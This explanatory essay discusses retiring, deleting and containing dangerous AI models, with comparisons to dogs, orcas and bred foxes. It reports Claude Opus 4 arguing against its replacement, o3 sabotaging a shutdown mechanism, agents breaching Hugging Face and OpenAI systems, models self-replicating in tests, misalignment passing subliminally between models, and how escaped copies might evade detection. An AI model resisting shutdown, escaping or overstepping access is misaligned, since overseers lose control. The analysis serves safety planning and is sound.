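Several kinds of test could check whether retraining has removed the cause of a fault. The developer should use some that the people and agents doing the retraining have never seen, and should include the work that the model will do. An agent that will operate other software needs tests in which it operates software, because polite answers in a conversation are weak evidence of how it would use a stolen password. The developer can also train a copy briefly on bad examples and compare how quickly the fault returns with how quickly it appears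 in a similar model that never had it. A much faster return would suggest that the cause was still there. Doing this to a copy in a secure environment harms nobody, whereas provoking a treated dog until it bites could undo the treatment.

Even a useful test can miss most of the harm. *The Impact of Excluding Food Guarding from a Standardized Behavioral Canine Assessment* studied shelter dogs, some of which guarded their food aggressively. Adopters reported 8 bites or other injuries from dogs identified as food guarders and 35 from the rest. Only about 316 of the nearly 8,000 adopted dogs were guarders, so guarders were around five times as likely as other dogs to cause a reported injury. But keeping all the guarders in the shelter would have prevented less than a fifth of the reported injuries. Similarly, an AI model that passes a test for deception may have another fault that nobody tested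 for.

A retrained model should therefore return to use gradually. Horwitz suggests setting goals for a dog at one, three and six months and at a year, and reconsidering the prognosis along the way. A developer could start with a few users and narrow permissions, keep monitoring the model, and withdraw it again if the fault reappears. The old weights should stay secured throughout, because retraining does not change them.

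The improvement needed depends on how much harm a single failure could do. A chatbot that flatters its users a tenth as often as it did before retraining may be good enough to release. The standard has to be far higher for agents that can break into other organisations' computers. If retraining cut the share of agents that attempt a break-in from 10% to 0.1%, about ten agents in a test of 10,000 would still attempt one. All the agents would therefore need to be kept in an environment they could not escape.

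## Deprecation and deletion: retiring a model and its descendants

Retraining a model does not get rid of its old weights, so a developer that withdraws a model from service still has to decide whether to store the weights or delete them. Retiring a model resembles killing an animal only if the developer deletes the weights and no copy remains anywhere.

A company can retire a model without deleting its weights. OpenAI calls a model "deprecated" once it has announced the model's retirement, but customers can still use the model until the shutdown date. After that date, the model no longer accepts requests through the standard API, the connection through which other companies' software uses it. A company can also remove a model from one product and keep it in another. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, but said in *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* that it would remain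 available through the API.

Anyone who restarts a stored model gets the same behaviour back, which is more than anyone could preserve of a dead animal. A laboratory might clone Luna, the mastiff cross that attacked cyclists, but the puppy would have her genes and none of what she had learned.

### Anthropic's promise to keep old models

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases to the public, and of future models that its own staff use significantly, for at least as long as the company exists. *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) explains that some users value particular models and that researchers can still learn from old ones. Anthropic also thinks that models might have interests that retirement could harm, though it calls this the most speculative of its reasons.

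Anthropic's other reason for preserving retired models is safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 faced being taken offline and replaced. It argued for its continued existence, especially if the replacement did not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but misbehaved when the scenario left it no ethical option. Anthropic is trying to train models to respond better to such situations. It also hopes that models will have less reason to resist retirement if they are not deleted afterward.

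Anthropic says it cannot keep every model in service because the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models. Storing the weights is much cheaper. Before retiring a model, Anthropic interviews it about its development and use and records any preferences about future models, but does not promise to act on them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 gave mostly neutral answers about its retirement but asked for a standard interview process and more help for users who would miss it. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and published a support page.

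Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through the full process. Anthropic retired it on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying subscribers, and to developers who apply for access, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Its interview answers included a request for somewhere to share its "musings". Anthropic gave it a newsletter and planned to publish an essay each week, after staff review, for at least three months. The company has not promised to do the same for other models, and it acknowledges that the interview setting can bias a model's answers.

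Opus 3 was Anthropic's most aligned model when it came out, and many users loved it. Its retirement therefore gives little idea of what the company would do with a model that had hurt people.

### Whether to keep the weights of a dangerous model

In *On model weight preservation*, the mathematician Haggstrom imagines that Anthropic releases a model and later discovers that the model is extremely good at designing biological weapons. Outsiders might steal the stored weights, or the model or a related one might copy them out. Haggstrom concludes that Anthropic should then break its promise to preserve the weights, and that it should not have made the promise if such a case is plausible.

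He also rejects the safety argument for the promise. He argues that if people have to adopt a policy to avoid provoking an AI system, they should not have built and released it. This is a fair criticism of the decision to release the system, but it doesn't help a developer that has already done so and must now retire it.

It is less clear whether the promise would reassure a model. Meditations on Digital Minds' *Model weight preservation* compares keeping weights to keeping a person's DNA. Someone who has died would still be dead even if their DNA were used to create a genetically identical person. Weights hold much more of a model's character than DNA holds of a person's, but the blog argues that even an exact psychological double in a distant galaxy would not help anyone survive death. An AI agent that identified with a single conversation, or with a particular running copy, could reason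 the same way and resist shutdown despite the promise.

To test whether a promise to keep a model's weights reduces misbehavior, developers could run the same fictional replacement scenario many times, tell the model in half the runs that its weights would be kept, and compare how often it misbehaved in each half. Anthropic's announcement includes no such comparison, so the safety benefit is still a hypothesis.

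There is a good case for keeping most models' weights, because storage is cheap, deletion is irreversible, and investigators may need the model later. The case is weaker for a model that could help somebody kill thousands of people, because the risk of theft accumulates. A 0.1% annual chance of theft would become about 2% over 20 years, and Anthropic has promised to keep weights for as long as it exists.

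One reader of Haggstrom's essay suggested keeping a dangerous model offline in a high-security facility, where researchers could study it until a fixed deletion date. This would prevent theft over the internet, but not by an insider. Meditations on Digital Minds favours a promise to preserve models with safety exceptions, partly because nobody would believe an absolute promise. Such exceptions seem right. Anthropic's promise already allows some deletions, since it does not cover a model that testers find dangerous before release or significant internal use.

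### Legal powers to withdraw a model

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, gives the European Commission powers over general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their products. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, the Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". If an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk to the EU, the Commission may also request measures to reduce that risk.

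The Commission's AI Office can first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Another article of the Act lets the Commission fine a provider that does not comply with the Commission's request.

The Act defines withdrawing an AI system as preventing its supply, and recalling it as getting it back from the organisations using it, taking it out of service or disabling it. None of these measures amounts to killing the model, because a provider could take them all and still keep the weights.

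### Orders to delete a model

American regulators have ordered companies to destroy models, but mostly because of how the companies obtained their data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, first did this in 2019. Margot Kaminski lists the main orders in a Jotwell review of two law articles.

| Company | Year | What the FTC objected to |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica | 2019 | Deceiving Facebook users to collect their data |
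| Everalbum | 2021 | Misleading users of a photo app about face recognition |
| WW (Weight Watchers) | 2022 | Collecting children's data without proper parental consent |
| Edmodo | 2023 | Collecting pupils' data without proper parental consent |
| Ring | 2023 | Giving staff access to private home videos |
| Rite Aid | 2024 | Using face recognition that wrongly flagged shoppers as suspects |
| Avast | 2024 | Selling people's browsing data after promising privacy |

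Only the Rite Aid case was mainly about harm an AI system caused while in use. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) points out that Weight Watchers had to delete any algorithms it had developed from the children's data, even though its use of algorithms was not the real issue.

Everalbum had to delete every model it had developed with its users' photos, according to the FTC. The law firm Mintz (2024) reports that the company, by then renamed Paravision, confirmed the deletion in January 2022, after being given 90 days to comply. Mintz takes this as proof that FTC orders have destroyed algorithms. They probably have, but the evidence is the company's own report, and proving that no copy of a file exists is much harder than confirming that an animal is dead.

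The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of crimes. In one five-day period, the system sent over 900 alerts for the same person from more than 130 stores across the country. The FTC alleged that staff acting on false alerts followed innocent customers, searched them, or told them to leave. The settlement banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for security for five years. It also required the company to delete the images it had collected and any models derived from them.

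The ban prevented further harm in Rite Aid's stores, which the deletion order alone might not have done. Outside vendors had supplied the software, and the order covered models derived from Rite Aid's images, so it did not necessarily reach the software that had made the false matches. A rule that selects models for deletion by the data they were derived from can miss dangerous models and destroy harmless ones.

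One of the articles that Kaminski reviews, by Christina Lee, therefore treats deletion for harmful use as a separate remedy, closer to a product recall. Recalls can range from warnings and minor repairs to ending production, and this range suits a model that many firms depend on. The other, by Daniel Wilf-Townsend, objects that the FTC's approach subjects a whole model to deletion if any of its training data was unlawful, however little the data contributed. The FTC may now order fewer deletions. According to Law360, Commissioner Mark Meador has described them as among "the more extreme measures", though he said all options were still available.

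### Why GPT-4o took so long to retire

No law stopped OpenAI from withdrawing GPT-4o, the model whose flattery had led to the rollback of April 2025, but users delayed its retirement. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. After protests, OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). OpenAI (2026) explains that some of these subscribers wanted more time to change how they worked and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

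Huiqian Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, analysed nearly 1,500 posts on X from the week in August when the model went offline. Over 33% described the model as more than a tool, and 22% described it as a companion, according to The Hans India's *Users mourn the loss of their ‘romantic’ companion*. People who post about losing a chatbot are unlikely to be typical of its users, so these figures describe only those who posted.

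OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about six months after its first attempt. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Mint's *OpenAI accused of ‘betrayal', sent ChatGPT cancellation warnings after GPT-4o shutdown* reports that free users had been unable to choose it since August, so that figure understates the demand. More than 21,000 people signed a petition to save the model. *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* (Small, 2026) also reports that OpenAI faced several wrongful death lawsuits that mentioned GPT-4o.

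Some ChatGPT users tried to build replacements for GPT-4o before it was gone, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) describes in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. Developers could keep using GPT-4o itself through the API. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) dates its removal from the API to January 2027, nearly a year and a half after OpenAI first withdrew it from ChatGPT.

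Restoring the model was an understandable way for OpenAI to ease the change for people who relied on it. But the qualities they missed were close to the ones that had made it dangerous for some of them. A developer that asks users whether to keep such a model will hear mostly from those who like it.

### Tilikum

Keepers have also held on to valuable animals after people died. In 1991 Tilikum, a male orca, and two other orcas drowned Keltie Byrne, a trainer who had slipped into their pool at Sealand of the Pacific in British Columbia. Sealand sold him to SeaWorld, which moved him to its park in Florida. In 1999 staff there found Daniel Dukes, who had apparently entered the pool at night, dead on Tilikum's back. In 2010 Tilikum pulled Dawn Brancheau, an experienced trainer, into the water and killed her.

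SeaWorld knew Tilikum was dangerous and did not let trainers swim with him, but Brancheau was lying on a ledge just under the water when he seized her. In *SeaWorld of Florida v. Perez* (2014), a federal appeals court upheld a finding that the company had exposed its trainers to a recognised danger and could have protected them with barriers or a minimum distance during shows. Tilikum returned to performing in 2011 and died in 2017 without killing anyone else.

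Killing the orca Tilikum in 1991 would have prevented the later deaths, but stricter confinement probably would have too. He was worth a great deal to SeaWorld as a performer and breeding male, while its trainers bore most of the risk. With GPT-4o, by contrast, some of the people who most wanted to keep the model were also those it was most likely to harm.

Tilikum also sired 21 calves, and SeaWorld did not stop breeding orcas until 2016. One of his sons, Tekoa, injured a trainer in the Canary Islands in 2007. Two years later, an orca named Keto killed a trainer at the same park, but Keto was not Tilikum's descendant. All these animals lived in captivity and performed for food, so their histories cannot show whether Tilikum passed on a tendency to attack. Researchers would have to control both breeding and upbringing to find out.

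### Breeding foxes for tameness

The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began an experiment of this kind in Siberia in 1959, with 30 male and 100 female foxes from fur farms. His colleague Lyudmila Trut described it in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999). Every month, an experimenter offered each pup food while trying to stroke and handle it. Researchers graded the foxes when they were seven or eight months old. Foxes in the lowest class fled from people or bit them, while the friendliest wagged their tails and whined.

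The researchers let only the tamest foxes breed, usually no more than 4 or 5% of the males and about 20% of the females. They did not train the foxes and kept contact with people brief, so that any change would come from breeding. By the sixth generation, they had to add an "elite" class for pups that eagerly sought human contact. Elite pups made up 18% of the tenth generation, 35% of the twentieth, and 70 to 80% by the time Trut wrote, after 30 to 35 generations.

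Researchers also moved newborn pups and embryos between tame and aggressive mothers to separate inheritance from upbringing. Trut reports that genes accounted for about 35% of the variation in how defensively foxes reacted to people. Breeders estimate the effect of selection with a simple formula:

R = h² × S

Here S is how much tamer the chosen parents are than the average of their generation, h² is the share of that difference that their young inherit, and R is how much tamer the next generation becomes. If tameness follows a bell curve and h² is 0.35, breeding from the tamest 5% of males and 20% of females would increase the next generation's tameness by about 0.6 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the animals vary). Removing only the least tame 5% of each sex would increase it by about 0.04, roughly a sixteenth as much.

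Killing the few dogs that seriously injure people does little to change the next generation, even if temperament is partly inherited. The foxes changed because the researchers kept most of them from breeding.

However, the experiment started with farmed foxes rather than wild ones. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord et al., 2019) traced their ancestors to Canadian fur farms, where people had bred foxes for decades. This weakens claims that Belyaev's selection produced the foxes' spotted coats and other physical changes. It is less of a problem for the finding that tameness increased, because Trut's figures track tameness across the experiment's generations.

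### Traits that pass between models through data

A fox inherits its genes from its two parents, but an AI model can acquire traits from an older model in more than one way. A developer can copy the old model's weights and continue training them, or train a different model on the old one's answers, as OpenAI did with answers about goblins. If a fault is visible in the answers, the developer can search for the examples that show it and remove them. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) found that this does not always prevent the new model from acquiring the fault.

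The researchers instructed a "teacher" model to love owls. The teacher then produced lists of numbers, and a program discarded any output not in the required format, so the remaining data contained no words about owls. The researchers trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same original model, on these numbers. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect.

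Harmful traits spread in the same way. In another experiment, the teacher was a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on insecure code. The researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from its output. Students trained on the remaining numbers still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of a set of open-ended questions, compared with less than 1% for students of ordinary teachers. Misalignment also spread through written solutions to maths problems, and a preference for a particular animal spread through computer code.

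A simplified version of the researchers' proof shows how unrelated data can do this. Suppose the teacher and student start from the same weights, and that giving the teacher its trait changes them by a small amount *d*. Let J be a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. On any set of prompts, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about J*d*. One small step of training the student to imitate those outputs changes its weights by about

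ηJᵀJd

where η is the step size and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. To see whether this moves the student in the teacher's direction, multiply the change by *d*:

d · (ηJᵀJd) = η|Jd|²

A square cannot be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the prompts are about. It moves the student towards the teacher unless the trait makes no difference to the outputs on those prompts. The proof covers only one small step, and real training takes many, so it makes the experiments less surprising but does not predict the strength of the effect.

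The result depends on the two models starting from the same or very similar weights. Otherwise, the student's J is a different table, and imitating the teacher may not move the student in the teacher's direction. In the experiments, a student based on Qwen2.5, another company's model, did not pick up the trait of a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano when trained on the teacher's numbers. Traits did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which the researchers attribute to a shared starting point. Transfer also failed when they put the teacher's data in the student's prompt instead of training on it.

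Later work found the effect to be fragile. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) reports that small changes, such as rewording the prompts in the training data, were usually enough to suppress it. This suggests an easy precaution, but it may not always work, so a developer would still have to test the student for any trait that could kill people.

### Which descendants to check

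A developer that retires a dangerous model should begin with the models most likely to have inherited the danger.

| Descendant | How it could have the fault | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Later checkpoints and fine-tuned versions | They began with the retired model's weights | Test every one for the fault |
| Models with the same or similar starting weights, trained on the retired model's outputs | The trait can pass through data that looks harmless | Test the models, because reading the data is not enough |
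| Models with unrelated starting weights, trained on its outputs | They can copy a fault that is visible in the data | Search the data, then test the models if the fault appears there |
| Future models trained on its saved outputs | The data outlasts the weights | Label the data and keep it out of training until somebody has checked it |

Some developers already retire a model and some of its descendants together. OpenAI's shutdown of 17 models, set for 23 October 2026, includes the versions that customers fine-tuned, according to Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026). But customers who kept their training examples can use them to fine-tune a newer model. If a fault came from those examples, the new version could have it too.

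To trace a model's descendants, developers need records of which weights each model started from and which models produced its training data. The FTC's orders similarly cover models that a company developed even partly from the data in question, and Rite Aid also had to tell others who had received its images to delete what they had made from them. A developer retiring a dangerous model could trace its outputs in the same way, but should test the descendants before deleting them, because many will be harmless.

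The developer should also check the retired model's ancestors and siblings. If the fault was already in the weights the retired model started from, other models built from those weights may have it too, even if they never used the retired model's data. Removing only the retired model's descendants would miss these models, just as killing Tilikum's calves would not have reduced the danger from Keto, an orca that was not descended from him.

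## Why removal fails when copies exist elsewhere

A developer can delete only the copies of a dangerous model that it can reach. Removal is easiest when the copies are running on the developer's own servers, harder when they are on other people's computers, and hardest when the model has copied itself to computers that nobody knows about.

### Many instances on the developer's own servers

A developer can shut down a popular chatbot without finding each of the huge number of conversations it holds at once. Arbel and colleagues point out that even a single conversation can move between chips in data centres on different continents. But the developer runs the software that assigns the work, so it can see which servers have loaded the model and order all of them to unload it. This is how OpenAI could end the evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack, in which roughly 700 agents took part.

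Suppose instead that people had to track down each copy separately. If they remove each copy with probability *p*, and each attempt is independent of the others, the chance of removing all *n* copies is

pⁿ

Even a team that succeeds 99% of the time will probably miss something if there are many copies.

| Number of copies | Chance of removing every copy | Average number missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.01 |
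| 10 | 90% | 0.1 |
| 100 | 37% | 1 |
| 700 | 0.09% | 7 |

To have a 99% chance of removing all 700, the team could afford to fail only about once in 70,000 attempts.

A central stop is equally reliable however many copies exist. If a single command to stop every copy works 99% of the time, the chance of stopping them all is 99% whether there are 100 copies or 700. But when the command fails, every copy keeps running. A developer can reduce that risk with a second method, such as cutting the power to the servers. If each method fails 1% of the time for unrelated reasons, both will fail once in 10,000 attempts.

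One good search might find all the copies hidden in the same way or miss them all, so attempts to remove scattered copies would not be fully independent either. This makes complete success more likely than the table suggests, but it also makes the team more likely to miss many copies at once.

### Whether the copies are one agent

Seven hundred instances of one model may not be a single opponent. Arbel and colleagues count agents by their goals, so an agent is any collection of AI processes that acts together to bring about a reasonably coherent set of aims.

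They illustrate this with a second version of their story about identical twins, Anna and Betty. In the first version, Betty did not care what happened to Anna, so punishing Anna never changed Betty's behaviour. In the second, each twin is content as long as either of them gets what she wants. Anna will confess to Betty's crimes, and may give Betty her own property so that nobody can seize it. To deter either twin, a court would have to punish both. The twins are equally alike in both versions, but only in the second are they a single agent for the court's purposes.

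A copy of an AI agent may include only its weights, or also its standing instructions and its whole conversation so far. Two instances with the same weights can have opposing tasks, such as attacking a network and defending it, so identical weights do not settle whether they are the same agent. Instances of different models can also work together, as GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's research model did in the attack on Hugging Face. An agent can therefore consist of only some of a model's instances, or include instances of several models.

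Some goals, which philosophers call indexical, refer to the agent that has them. Arbel and colleagues give the example of wanting to climb Mount Kilimanjaro, a wish that a friend's climb does not satisfy. An AI agent might likewise want to be the one that helps its user. If so, a copy elsewhere that helped the user would not achieve the original's goal.

There is a little evidence on how models treat their copies. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt added that the computer held the only copy of the model, which would never run again after a shutdown. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models care about their copies. They may be right, but the extra sentence may simply have made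 the shutdown sound more dramatic. It would be more informative to tell the model that an identical copy would keep running elsewhere and see whether it resisted less.

The number of agents matters most when people cannot reach some of the copies. If the copies share a goal, those still running may continue the work of the ones people have stopped. If they do not, people may learn little about the others from knowing what one copy was trying to do.

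### Weights that other people hold

In April 2024, researchers at Microsoft Research Asia released WizardLM-2, a family of open-weight models, and took it down a few hours later. In a post quoted by Android Authority, they admitted that they had "accidentally missed" a required test for toxic output. By then, several people had downloaded the model and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* concluded that nobody could effectively remove it from the internet.

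That judgement has held up so far. In July 2026, more than two years later, another user's upload of the largest version was still available. Its Hugging Face page, *WizardLM 2 8x22B*, showed 9,808 downloads in the previous month. Some of these were probably repeat or automated downloads, so the number of people using the model may be much smaller.

Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 because the company had skipped a test, not because anyone had found the model dangerous, so the case does not show what a determined effort to remove it would have achieved. Hosting sites could have taken down every new upload, which would have made the model harder to find but left the files on people's own drives. Nobody has a complete list of those files, and each holder can delete only their own.

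A breeder who discovers a dangerous trait in a litter already sold is in a better position than a developer whose dangerous AI system has been copied elsewhere. The breeder can write to the buyers, and a buyer with one puppy cannot quickly produce a thousand more.

The developer of an open-weight model also cannot see what people do with it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* contrasts this with Claude, which runs on systems that Anthropic oversees. Anthropic found that some people were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and banned their accounts. It could not have done this if they had been running Claude on their own hardware. Users who hold the weights can also remove a model's safeguards. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compares an open-weight model to a helper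 that people can take home and use as they like.

There are good reasons to release weights anyway. In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. According to CBS News, they argued that these models make advanced AI more accessible and let more people find and fix flaws. The companies also say that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. Hugging Face's investigation supports this last point, because its staff turned to an open-weight model when commercial ones refused to help.

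The benefits of releasing weights may well outweigh the risks for most models. But a developer that releases them can no longer suspend the model if somebody later discovers a danger, so it needs stronger evidence of safety before release than a developer that can still switch its model off.

Weights that a developer meant to keep private can also be stolen. According to ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report, security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below level three on a five-level scale from RAND, an American research organisation. Level three suggests that a company can withstand ordinary cyberattacks but not espionage by technically advanced states. The ratings come from two people familiar with the matter, so outsiders can't check them. But Anthropic itself said that countering such states would require more investment, while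 OpenAI said it used multiple layers of protection.

The people who copied WizardLM-2 reposted it publicly. A spy agency would presumably keep a stolen model secret, so the developer might not know that another copy existed.

### Why nobody can prove that every copy is gone

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains that even a company that has honestly deleted a model may be unable to prove it. Developers normally keep copies of the weights on many chips while training a large model, and they save checkpoints along the way. The weights of the top open-weight models take up about 1 terabyte, which fits on one portable drive. Training records could show where the weights were supposed to go, but someone might have extracted a copy from the hardware without leaving a record, which would be easier for the developer than for an outsider.

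Barnett thinks the release of a catastrophically dangerous model would be almost impossible to reverse. If only a limited group had received the weights, authorities might be able to stop them from spreading further, but it would be extremely difficult to confirm that nobody had made another copy. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wants governments to preserve their ability to restrain AI development. The point about deletion depends only on how easy it is to copy a file, so a reader can accept it without supporting that policy.

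### Weights that a model has copied itself

In controlled tests, some AI models copied themselves to another computer without human help when researchers instructed them to. Landymore's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* also includes objections from Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity specialist. He says the researchers deliberately placed vulnerabilities in the test environments, which were often as easy to get through as "soft jelly". He thinks the results might look far less alarming on a real company's network with even moderate monitoring.

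He adds that large models are hard to move unnoticed, because each copy could mean sending 100 gigabytes across the network. At 1 gigabit per second, that would take about 13 minutes, and a 1-terabyte model would take more than two hours. A company that monitors its outgoing traffic has a good chance of noticing the transfer. But somebody also has to act on what the monitoring finds, and in June OpenAI's staff let a suspicious test run continue.

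Breaking out of a test environment is also different from stealing the weights. Developers generally keep the servers that run a model separate from the ones where its agents carry out commands. An agent that escapes onto the internet may therefore still be without access to its own weights, and would have to break into better-protected systems to get them.

No model weights are publicly known to have left a developer in the incidents of 2026. The agents in the Hugging Face attack downloaded four private code repositories, according to *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026). The weights are still a reasonable concern because the agents also gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure, according to Axios.

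OpenAI (2026) brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its understanding of what the models had done inside its network. OpenAI has also said it is tightening access to model weights. Both steps are sensible, but a published audit showing that no weights left the network would be stronger evidence than a lack of reports that they did. Developers should publish such an audit after any incident in which agents gain this much access.

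If a model copied itself onto computers outside its developer's control, there might be nobody able to remove it. The developer could stop only the instances it runs itself. The owner of a computer running a copy could switch that computer off, but might not know the copy was there. Any copies on other computers would keep running.

### What an escaped copy would want

An escaped copy might not continue the original's plans. Those plans may exist partly in the original instance's context, such as its task and its notes, and a new instance started from the weights alone would have none of this. Arbel and colleagues therefore doubt that the agent would always see copying its weights as an escape. If its goals were indexical, meaning that they referred to itself in particular, it might not care whether the copy succeeded.

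This could make some AI agents less inclined to copy themselves. It would not make an escaped copy harmless, because the copy would have the original's abilities and could receive new instructions from whoever found it. It also means a developer could not rely on the original to predict what the copy would do or call it back. Even if the original cooperated fully, it might know no more about the copy's plans than Anna knew about Betty's.

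### What a copy needs to keep running

Stored weights can sit on a drive for years, but running a copy requires computing hardware. Barnett estimates that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train, yet can then run on a cluster of only a few. Many companies and some criminals could obtain such a cluster, but most homes don't have that much hardware. A top gaming graphics card has about 32 gigabytes of memory, so it would take more than 30 of them to hold a 1-terabyte model, although compression can reduce the number.

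Running a model also "always costs someone money", according to the security company Symantec in Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026). Thieves avoid the cost by using other people's systems. An escaped copy might do the same, or earn or steal money to rent computers. Either way, it would risk detection, because owners notice large bills and slow machines, and rental companies can ask who their customers are.

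The copy would then have to keep its access to the computers it runs on. Owners replace old hardware, change passwords and install security updates even when they don't know a copy is there, and any of these could end that access. A wolf pack similarly cannot stay where there is nothing to eat. These limits make a large, lasting population of escaped copies less likely than the ease of copying a file suggests.

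Arbel and colleagues want to use this need for resources to control AI agents. They propose a new kind of company, run by AI agents but owned by identifiable people, which would hold the computing power and money that the agents use. A court could then seize those assets after a harmful act. This could work well for agents that do business openly, but a copy on stolen hardware would have no reason to join. The law could, however, require companies that rent out computers to deal only with registered customers.

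The hardware limit is also likely to weaken. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Better methods could let people build equally capable models that run on much cheaper machines, although these methods do not shrink a file that somebody has already stolen.

### When surviving copies multiply

A surviving copy of an AI model could replace the deleted copies as fast as it could get hardware to run them, whereas the survivors of a partly culled wolf pack need at least a breeding season to replace their losses.

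Suppose 700 copies are running, and once a week a removal team finds and stops 99% of them. The first sweep leaves seven copies on average. If the number of copies then doubles every day, those seven become 896 by the next sweep, so the total grows despite the team's success rate. If the team sweeps every six days instead, the seven become only 448, and the total shrinks from one sweep to the next.

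In general, let *g* be the number of copies that each survivor becomes between one sweep and the next. The total grows on average if

g × (1 − p) > 1

If a team removes 99% of the copies in each sweep, the total still grows if each survivor becomes more than 100 copies before the next one. That threshold drops to 10 copies if the team removes only 90%, and a survivor that doubles daily passes it in less than four days.

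Doubling every day is an invented rate, probably too fast for a large model that needs scarce chips. The formula is still useful because it separates two ways of regaining control. Finding more copies raises *p*, and making it harder for them to obtain hardware lowers *g*. Modest improvements in both could work as well as a nearly perfect search.

### Getting control back after copies have spread

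Most recovery proposals try to do one of these two things or, if that fails, to shut off the networks and power that computers need. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives an initial list of emergency measures, including tracing hardware, checking identities and shutting down parts of the electricity grid. Other plans include shutting down networks. The table adds the likely weaknesses and costs of each measure.

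| Measure | What it would do | Where it could fail | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing the hardware, for example through internet addresses | Let people find and switch off the machines running copies | Copies spread across many home computers | Investigators' time and some loss of privacy |
| Identity checks by cloud providers, financial services and online job sites | Make it harder for copies to rent computers or earn money | Stolen identities and people willing to help | Delays for ordinary customers |
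| Disconnecting networks | Stop copies from spreading and coordinating | Copies that can run without a connection | Interrupted payments, communications and deliveries |
| Cutting power | Stop most computers in an area | Backup generators, and weights stored on drives | Danger to patients, and to food and water supplies |

Barnett and colleagues consider it relatively straightforward, technically, to shut down copies that are confined to data centres. If a system has spread widely to personal computers, they say it is unclear whether anyone could shut it down at all.

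They also graded the technical readiness of various longer-term measures. Tracking shipments of AI chips and inspecting data centres both received a high grade, meaning no technical obstacle remains. Chips that securely report their location received a low grade, as did monitoring or restricting consumer computers. These grades are preliminary and don't cover whether governments would agree to act. Still, the most developed tools are for data centres, where removal would be easiest anyway.

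More drastic measures might not work either. Barnett discusses a RAND report on extreme options, such as shutting down the global internet or setting off electromagnetic pulses at high altitude to disable electronics. Some data centres are shielded against such pulses, so a copy could survive a pulse that destroyed hospital equipment.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides the response into two steps. Responders first contain the copies, cutting off the data centres, networks or power they depend on so that they can't operate freely. This step can succeed even if some copies survive, as long as they stay contained. Responders then have to eliminate the threat before they restore services. If they reconnect everything too soon, dormant copies on scattered devices could start up again, and people would have endured the shutdown for nothing.

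The right kind of containment depends on the cause. For accidental failures, such as many AI agents interacting too quickly for people to follow, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock trading. They do little harm if they go off by mistake, because operators can quickly reset them. A system that deliberately resists control might adapt to an automatic response, so he recommends increasingly severe measures that officials must authorise. At the most severe level, governments would shut down critical infrastructure and accept catastrophic damage to prevent something worse.

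A long power cut across a whole continent would kill many people. As with suspending a model, whether it could be justified depends on how the harm it would cause compares with the harm it would probably prevent. If the copies were only sending spam or mining cryptocurrency, the power cut would be a mistake even if it removed them all.

### "Extremely costly" and "impossible" recovery

Gruetzemacher takes his definition of loss of control from the 2026 International AI Safety Report. It covers cases in which nobody controls an AI system any longer and getting control back would be "extremely costly" or "impossible". He argues that governments need response plans for the first kind of case but have to prevent the second, because a response plan wouldn't help.

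The distinction is useful for planning but could be hard to apply during an incident. Officials who had found no copies for a month would not know whether they had removed them all or missed some dormant ones. They would also have to guess how much more disruption the public would tolerate. Recovery might be technically possible but take longer than a country could manage without power.

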